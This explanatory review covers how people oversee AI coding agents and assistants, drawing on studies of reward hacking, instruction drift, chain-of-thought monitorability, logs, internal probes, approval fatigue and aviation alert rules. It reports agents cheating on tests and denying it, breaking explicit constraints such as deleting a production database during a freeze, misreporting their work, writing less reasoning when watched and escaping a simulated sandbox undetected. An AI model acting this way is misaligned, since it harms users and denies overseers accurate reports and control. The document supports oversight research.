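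Since agents often go ahead despite the evidence, the harness could make the decision for them. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes three checks before a tool call. The first confirms that every required field is present, and the second reads the current state of the system, trying up to five times. In the third, a separate model reads the conversation, but not the agent's reasoning, and judges whether the user authorised the action. The first two checks do not depend on any model's confidence, so they would still work if the agent became overconfident. The third keeps the agent's reasoning from influencing the judgement, but both models read the same conversation, so if a fault had deleted the user's instruction not to proceed, it would be missing for both.

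## Can overseers notice a change of strategy when the work still looks competent?

Abstention depends on uncertainty, but a coding agent that games a test can be rightly confident that the test will pass. An agent that has dropped an instruction can be just as capable. For example, it may use a correct command to delete a table an hour after a user told it to leave the database alone. Uncertainty scores miss both cases because each agent correctly carries out the action it has chosen.

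*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists making mistakes and pursuing "an unsanctioned strategy" as separate things that monitoring should detect.

### How a capable system leaves its task

A shortcut passes the check on a piece of work without serving the check's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking, because training and testing reward whatever passes. In 2026, AISI tested five leading models for reward hacking on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five took forbidden shortcuts and that most would not admit it when asked. Asking the model is therefore a poor check, for the same reason that the position-fix alarm on the *Royal Majesty* was.

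In instruction drift, an agent stops following something the user said earlier but carries on with the rest of the task. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on all changes. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the agent reported what it had done only after the data was gone. Drift can happen in two ways that look the same from outside. The instruction may have dropped out of the context, for example when the harness summarised a long conversation, or it may still be there but have less influence than later text.

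An agent's habits can also change within a session. Yan describes a coding agent that moved files to the trash, where the user could have recovered them. Later in the same session, after a move command failed, it permanently deleted five project folders. Anyone who had watched it use the trash would have had some reason to trust it with the folders.

Character drift occurs when a system's manner or attitude changes but its command of the subject stays the same. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT changed the model's character for everyone at once by making it flatter its users. Character can also shift within one conversation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* gives the early example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 kept telling a journalist that it loved him, although he tried for two hours to return to normal searches. That shift was obvious, but flattery is easy to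 miss because people who hear that their plan is good have little reason to object.

A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested or observed. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, though this does not show that it behaved differently. If a model does behave differently under test, an auditor who sends it the same benchmark questions every week may be measuring a test mode that ordinary users never see.

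### What developers catch in real sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions that developers had made public, from 1,639 software projects. They used GPT-5.4 to find every place where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass threw out nearly half the candidates for lack of evidence, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts read 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

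| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| It misreported its own work | 23% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10% |
| It ran a malformed command | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one episode could show several problems. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer relative to the number of messages developers sent. But broken constraints and inaccurate reports appeared in a growing share of episodes, while the share with faulty code shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than obedience to instructions or honest reporting, which are harder to measure.

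The sessions suggest that bad code is not a reliable warning that an agent has ignored instructions. Broken constraints and faulty code turned up in the same session only 0.71 times as often as they would by chance. Part of that gap may come from mixing two kinds of tool, since broken constraints were more common with command-line agents and faulty code with agents built into an editor. Still, these figures give no reason to infer from good code that an agent kept to its instructions.

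Forgetting seems to explain few of the episodes. The analysis attributed 4% to context the agent had failed to carry forward and 36% to a failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. The cause of another 27% could not be determined. These figures are rough, because GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts on the cause only 72% of the time.

Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution in the log. In 91% of those, the agent corrected itself after the developer objected, and in 3% it did so unprompted. The 3% figure is probably too low, because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if a developer had objected. They would usually miss cases where the agent noticed and repaired its own mistake first. For the same reason, the study doesn't measure how many departures from the task developers failed to notice.

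In Yan's 30 public incidents, no report described anyone spotting the problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only once it had done damage. People rarely write up a problem they stopped in time, so these numbers cannot show how often overseers are late. In five of the incidents, the user had relied on a written instruction as though software enforced it. One of these users had asked to see a list of old notes before anything was deleted, and the agent deleted thousands of current ones. A commenter pointed out that the request, which had no punctuation, could be read another way.

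### When a teammate's shortcut is accepted

Agents, users and tasks all vary in real sessions, so researchers cannot use the logs to isolate what makes an agent change its strategy. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested one possible cause in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

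Some agents worked alone. Others worked in teams and could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each entry "accepted" if the program passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The results for the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, were as follows:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
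| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

The model's weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same. The difference came from a file that other agents had written, which makes this an uncommanded mode change. An overseer who had tested the model alone would have expected about one agent in 14 to cheat.

The 94% does not apply to language models in general. In a later experiment, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 86% did when it contained one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one of Anthropic's models, and mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

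Vaid suggests that the label may act as permission, or that the record may simply show agents a method that works. Both seem to play a part. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat.

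The effect also lasted beyond the first problem. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect seems to have depended on the earlier conversation.

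The cheating rates are probably higher than an overseer would see in practice, because every problem had a faulty test that honest work could never pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But in one experiment, a third of the agents cheated without a planted example, in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents worked alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when they worked in teams with an empty record and without the sentence. Someone writing instructions for a team of agents might easily include such a sentence without thinking of it as a change.

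### Reading the model's reasoning

Visible reasoning can reveal a strategy before the agent carries it out. In Vaid's experiments, agents that copied an accepted cheat often wrote that the team's record showed the approach was acceptable. A user looking only at the finished program would have seen passing tests.

Few people will read thousands of lines of reasoning, and operators tend to watch the process instead of the mode indicator. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers therefore often use a second AI model to read all of an agent's actions and reasoning, whether or not anyone suspects a change, and raise an alarm. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor recognises the harm. Monitoring fails if any one condition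 is not met, and the paper proposes that developers publish an indicator for each.

One requirement is that the model needs to write down its thinking, and models need to do this less than they used to. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working, rating each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about six minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. Deciding to write code that gets around a test is surely simpler than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a model that can solve such a problem without writing anything could presumably make that decision without writing it down. AISI's result does not show how often models do this.

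Ordinary progress seems to make models better at reasoning without writing. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, found that models do this better when their base model has a lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers try to lower perplexity because better prediction makes a model more capable. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved its reasoning without writing.

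Recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to, though AISI has no figures for how common this is in everyday use.

Wang, Low and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can reason silently may still write its plans down, but they expect reasoning to become less informative as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each said that one of their recent models is harder to monitor than its predecessor. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct would require long reasoning or be hard to hide.

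Most users could not read an agent's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, found in May 2026 that OpenAI showed customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out unless the customer asked for it. A summary may well omit the sentence where the agent explains why it is skipping a step.

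If a model's visible reasoning includes a plan to game the test, that is a strong reason to inspect the result, but the absence of such a plan is a much weaker reason to trust it, because the same model produces both the reasoning and the work.

### Records of what the agent did

A log of commands and file changes is more independent than the agent's own account because the harness writes it, not the model. It can show that an agent edited a test file, deleted a folder or never ran the tests it said had passed. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for the research group METR, writes that recent incidents were much easier to notice because they left a great deal of evidence in logs and reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged one of them within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a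 half hours before anyone stopped it. Rein argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display an agent's activity as carefully as any other critical security system, since a log is of little use if the agent can alter it.

A log can also show whether agents follow standing instructions. Many software projects keep these in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of such files from 268 projects and 6,541 code changes by agents, then turned the instructions into automatic checks.

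1. A language model picked out instructions that were explicit and that a change to the code could visibly obey or break.
2. Another model wrote several small programs to test for each instruction, working from a description of the behaviour, and a set of examples to try them on.
3. The researchers kept a program only if it handled enough of the examples correctly and at least one independently written program agreed with it.
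4. They ran the surviving programs on the agents' real changes.

The agents obeyed more often than not overall, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. A user who saw an agent obey the first few lines of the file might reasonably assume that it had read and accepted the rest. Unlike the study by Tang and colleagues, this method does not depend on anyone noticing a breach, but it cannot check an instruction that leaves no trace in the code, such as a request to ask before starting.

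Records are less helpful when the same actions could serve either strategy. An agent that edits a test may be cheating or fixing a faulty test. An agent that tailors its code to a test may read the same files, make the same number of edits and run the same tests as an honest one, so only the content of the code shows the difference. Software can detect such code when its developers can specify what to look for. In Vaid's first experiment, 78% of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged were real cheats, and after a revision the figure was above 99%. But the detector was built for one type of shortcut, on problems designed to tempt agents into it.

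Changes in the overall pattern are even harder to interpret, and an overseer can notice one without understanding it. Stella Laurenzo found in her Claude Code logs that the number of files read per edit had fallen, but the drop could have come from a new strategy, a lower effort setting or different work.

AISI has also tested a monitor that checks only actions. In a simulation, it asked models to try to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, according to 凤凰网, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of how often a deployed model would do this. But it suggests that a monitor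 that was adequate for last year's models may miss more with this year's.

### Reading internal activity

If a model need not write its reasoning down, an overseer can try to read the activity inside it. Probes for wrong answers do this, and researchers can build similar ones for other states. Vaid used a simple kind, a difference-of-means probe, to ask whether an accepted cheat registers inside the small model Llama-3.1-8B as permission. Such a probe needs two sets of examples, here some in which the instructions permit cheating and some in which they do not. If m₁ and m₀ are the model's average internal activity in the two sets, the direction from one to the other is d = m₁ − m₀. For new activity *a*, the score is

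score = (a − m₀) · d / (d · d)

where the dot multiplies two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the results. Activity equal to m₀ scores 0, and activity equal to m₁ scores 1.

On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted averaged 0.49 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.61), and agents that saw the same cheat without a label averaged 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47). The intervals overlap, so there is only weak evidence that the label itself made a difference inside the model. Both intervals are well above 0, however, which suggests that seeing the cheat moved the model's activity towards its state when told that cheating was allowed.

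The same arithmetic could track character drift, which happens in steps too small for a reader to notice. With examples of flattering and candid replies, an overseer could score each turn of a conversation for flattery and plot the scores, which might show a slow rise long before any single reply looked odd. The overseer would have to choose the traits in advance, though, so this method would miss changes nobody thought to look for, such as when OpenAI's Codex began putting goblins in its code.

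*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text without needing a list of traits.

1. The researchers record the model's internal activity at one point in a text, as a long list of numbers.
2. A copy of the model turns the numbers into a written description.
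3. A second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone.
4. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing them accurately, so the description has to carry the information.

During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions of internal activity revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Someone reading only its answers and reasoning would have missed this. The researchers confirmed their audit findings with other methods. This was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions that are true or even readable, so a fluent description can mislead a reader just as a fluent answer can.

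In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to working on tools that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activity directly. Only the provider can run these monitors on a closed model like Claude, so customers have to rely on the provider to pass on any warning.

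A monitor that reads the model's internal activity could run continuously instead of waiting for an overseer to become suspicious, which would help detect uncommanded changes. It also would not depend on what the model writes. But internal activity, like an uncertainty score, depends on the context. If the harness has dropped the user's instruction to leave the database alone, the activity will probably show no conflict. A program that compares the agent's commands with a separately stored copy of the instruction could still catch a command that deletes data.

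## Do people act on an AI system's warnings?

A correct warning prevents harm only if it changes what the overseer does. Pilots often look at a mode display and carry on as before, and most Claude Code users kept a lower effort setting after the program notified them of it. Experiments on AI advice help explain this because the researchers know which answers were wrong and can see who relied on them.

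### What readers can tell from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge from the text alone whether a model's answers are right. Each participant saw 40 exam or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also calculated each model's own confidence from its token probabilities.

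The 122 readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when given ordinary explanations. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained useful information about their errors that the explanations did not convey.

Another 179 people read explanations that varied in wording and length. Readers trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" and more when it began "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them spot errors. An assistant that has silently got worse may still write long explanations, which would keep its readers confident.

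Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. In those cases, readers judged the model's answers more accurately, but they did not get more of the exam questions right, because they had no better answer when they doubted the model's. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning is of little use to readers who don't know a better answer unless they can also look it up, ask an expert or stop.

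### Hedges, highlights and disclaimers

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, with answers from a small GPT-4o model that were right half the time. Participants could check each answer by following its links or searching the web. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty information, and the rest saw one of three uncertainty displays.

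| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Uncertain words highlighted in red | 89% | 57% | 65% |

A good warning would make people agree less often with wrong answers without changing how often they agree with right ones. Highlighting raised agreement with both, though only the overall increase, from 67% to 73%, was statistically significant. People who saw the scores for each step checked less. They clicked a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the model's account of its own uncertainty instead of an outside source.

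The displays might have worked better with more accurate scores. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical uncertainty estimates, which are often too confident, so their result does not show how people would respond to accurate ones. They also describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers. An impersonal statement that there was uncertainty worked less well. One advantage of a hedge at the start of an answer is that it is in the text the overseer is already reading.

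Readers can't tell from a general disclaimer whether the answer it accompanies is reliable. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested risk messages about AI health information on 500 people. Those who saw a message rated their trust in language models at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who didn't, but they were just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on a model. A disclaimer may even backfire, since *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people can take a line such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty.

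### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A silent shift can lead to both kinds of error that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*: errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm.

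*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes close to testing a silent drop in reliability. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
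|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the images in front of them, so they did not depend on the suggestions. The researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product might have a different effect. But an error rate of 30% is high, which should have made the change easier to notice.

Citing evidence for an answer can make bad advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant called CORA that cites medical sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

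The citations mattered most when the physician was right and CORA was wrong. In those cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 out of 25 times when they thought no citation supported CORA, but only 8 out of 23 times when they thought at least one did. The experiment did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who were already half persuaded may have been more willing to see them as supporting CORA. Even so, a citation is a poor safeguard if the system that wrote the answer also picked the source.

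Checking an AI's work also takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This is a concern with agents, whose output can run to thousands of lines.

Results from ordinary practice are less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable difference between clinical notes written by physicians with and without the chatbot's help (P = 0.81), so the physicians do not seem to have copied its assessments. The comparison does not show whether they would have caught a serious error.

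### Twenty-three pilots in recreated accidents

Some of the strongest evidence that a warning can change behaviour comes from a flight simulator. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) recreated the conditions of fatal mountain accidents and recruited 23 pilots to fly in them. The pilots had to take off from Telluride, Colorado, at 39°C in a fully loaded Beech G36, a small propeller aircraft. Hot, thin air reduces engine power and lift, so the aircraft could barely climb.

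The researchers randomly gave each pilot one of two assistants, without saying which was the new one. LISA, their own design, read the same flight data the pilot could see and compared it with reports of past accidents. It gave short written and spoken alerts without being asked. The other assistant was Claude 3 Opus, connected to the aircraft's manuals and other flying material. It answered by text or voice, but only when the pilot asked it a question.

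In the first scenario the engine had partly failed, as shown by a dial reading 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The right response was to abandon the take-off. In the second scenario the engine worked, but the wind favoured the more dangerous runway. The wing flaps also had to be up, the opposite of what pilots learn on most training aircraft. A 419-page handbook explained this requirement. Pilots had two attempts to climb to 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains.

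| Result | With LISA | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the take-off with the failing engine | 80% | 0% |
| Cleared the mountains | 100% | 36% |

Nine of the eleven pilots with Claude stopped using it after the first scenario. The other two asked it about the flaps and got the wrong setting, which matched what they had learned on other aircraft. Both crashed. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the false answer contributed to the crashes by settling the pilots' justified doubts.

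The trial had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show that pilots with Claude did worse than they would have alone. In the second scenario, four of the nine pilots who ignored Claude cleared the mountains and neither of the two who used it did, but two people are too few for a comparison. LISA's advantage is much clearer, but the reason for it is uncertain. LISA sent messages without being asked, kept them short and drew on accidents very like the ones in the test. Claude had access to the same documents, but a pilot who did not suspect the engine had no reason to ask about it, and a model label that users have to look up has the same weakness.

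Every flight also involved real danger, whereas most sessions with an AI assistant are uneventful. A detector that runs on every session will therefore raise many false alarms.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1% of sessions have shifted, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 sessions, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
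|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not shifted | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that have shifted, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of normal sessions that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

Catching all 100 shifts would barely raise the share of warnings that are correct, to 17%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 65%. Requiring two detectors with the original 5% rate to agree would raise it to 77% and miss nine more real shifts, but only if their errors were independent, which is unlikely if both read the same damaged context.

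An alarm that is right 15% of the time is informative, since it makes a shift 15 times as likely as it was before the alarm. Checking it is worthwhile if the harm from a missed shift would be more than about 6.5 times the burden of a check. By that standard, an overseer should investigate every alarm about an agent that could delete a database, but could reasonably ignore alarms about one that suggests recipes.

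The overseer gets five or six false alarms for each real one. If each check takes ten minutes, finding one real shift takes more than an hour. An overseer who gets tired of this and checks only a third of the alarms will find about 30 of the 100 shifts, even if the detector did well in testing.

People's treatment of computer security warnings suggests that they would often ignore an AI system's warnings too. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reviews research on security warnings and reports that most studies found users dismissing them more often than they should. Some researchers blame habituation, which means responding less to a signal after seeing it often, and others blame misunderstanding of the warnings. Even alarms about immediate physical danger can lose their effect. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had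 ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, according to Kahn and colleagues.

### Approving without reading

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, which gives the user a chance to stop a change of strategy. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. To test how people respond to dangerous commands, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced the command in one request per session with a clearly dangerous one.

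Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to human approval, so it had a reason to publish an unflattering figure. Still, fatigue within the session cannot fully explain the low refusal rate, since it was only about 17% near the start.

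*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, published in Communications of the ACM, cites a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay vigilant for rare events for more than about half an hour. Users face much the same task when they supervise an agent that works for several hours and rarely does anything dangerous.

Many users stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so reading the request carefully would not help a user who can't see the file.

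Designers can misread interviews and surveys if they assume that users who approve an agent's actions trust it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A harness that learned from past approvals could therefore give an agent standing permission for actions the user approved only out of fatigue.

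Fewer requests do not necessarily lead to more careful decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

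The third group saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 40% for the people who decided on each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. People in this group approved by hand 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, or a request under their own rule may have looked more legitimate. The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan could not isolate the reason.

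### Training, pauses and second reviewers

Airlines train pilots in simulators that introduce faults, so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand. Communications of the ACM suggests similar training for new AI users, who would see examples of both wrong and right output before they form habits. There is little direct evidence for such training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they are also trained to use it.

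People who know the subject seem better able to resist an AI system's wrong suggestions. The most experienced radiologists resisted them more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still followed them more than half the time. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, those further along in their training were much less susceptible to automation bias. That sample is small, and a company cannot give every user of an assistant years of medical training.

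Training can also make people distrust automation too much. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose operators tended to trust the automation, with the Navy's AEGIS system, where training and procedures favoured human judgement. In their account, bias against the automation caused harm in the AEGIS case, and they conclude that even a well-trained organisation can have mishaps under stress.

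Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people in 2021. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than others. The dermatology physicians also had to commit to an answer first, but they still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

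The eye movements of airline crews suggest that a second human reviewer may have the same habits as the first. An automatic reviewer does not get tired, and Anthropic ran its own on the same dangerous commands it had shown the testers.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The program blocked 89% of the commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the rate to 89.6%. In this test, a person was a weak backup for the program. But the test used clearly dangerous commands, whereas a silent shift may consist of actions that are each harmless. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

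### Learning or habituation

The discouraging figures come mostly from requests that arrive constantly and look alike. Claude Code users approve 97% of commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A plan describes the work in terms the user can judge, and it arrives before the work begins. The rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, although some rejections may only be requests for improvements.

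Experienced users might also learn where to focus. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users give the agent more autonomy with experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), citing Anthropic's measurements, adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the whole session instead of judging each command, which could make them better at noticing a change of strategy.

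The number of approvals alone doesn't show whether overseers have learned or habituated. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) points out that repeated use can change how often people follow a tool, which is an improvement if they follow it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Overseers who approve more safe commands as they gain experience have learned something if they still block the dangerous ones, but have habituated if they approve more of those too. The testers' falling refusal rate looks like habituation.

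Learning also requires feedback. A pilot who ignores a correct alert soon discovers the mistake, but a programmer who approves a command that leaks a password may never learn of the leak. The programmer also saves a little time by approving each harmless command unread. The evidence therefore favors habituation when approval requests are frequent. The pilots' results are encouraging for rare, specific alerts, but they cover only two short scenarios. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested real-time risk warnings in people's own ChatGPT and Claude conversations, says longer trials are needed to find out whether users keep paying attention once the novelty wears off.

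## What should overseers be shown, and what should they check for themselves?

People respond better to rare, specific alerts than to a constant stream of requests, so a useful display has to leave most things out. Aircraft and ship regulators have already decided which changes a crew must be told about.

### Rules for cockpits and ships' bridges

The current US rule on autopilot displays in airliners dates from 2006. eCFR's *Flight guidance system* requires manufacturers to indicate the current mode and any armed modes, transitions and reversions. An armed mode takes over when a condition is met, such as the plane reaching a given altitude. A reversion is a fallback to a mode the pilot did not select. The rule adds that "selector switch position is not an acceptable means of indication". A switch shows what the pilot asked for, but the automation may be doing something else. If the autopilot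 disconnects, each pilot must get a visual and an audible warning unlike any other in the cockpit.

*AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how to comply, recommends that annunciations show what the system is doing, what it will do next and which target it is using. When an armed mode takes over, the display should box or flash the new mode for about ten seconds. Manufacturers can leave out annunciations for changes that make no difference to the crew. A mode that lasts only a few seconds still needs an annunciation if the pilot's inputs would have a different effect during it.

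The FAA acknowledges that a busy crew may not notice a mode annunciation. If missing the change would be dangerous, the manufacturer should add an alert. The FAA also asks for an alert when the autopilot has been holding a strong correction for some time, a principle it calls "bark before bite". The crew of China Airlines 006 had no such alert. When a pilot switches off a type of guidance, the disappearance of its symbol is not enough to indicate the change, because the symbol can disappear for other reasons.

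After the *Royal Majesty* ran aground, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Chamber of Shipping asked for critical alarms that sound until someone silences them. It also asked for bridge systems that take positions from several independent receivers, compare them automatically and alert the crew to any large difference. The ship had two independent receivers, but the autopilot could not compare their positions and the officers did not. The NTSB also wanted manufacturers to work out how each component could fail and how that would affect the rest of the system, and to repeat this analysis whenever the equipment changes.

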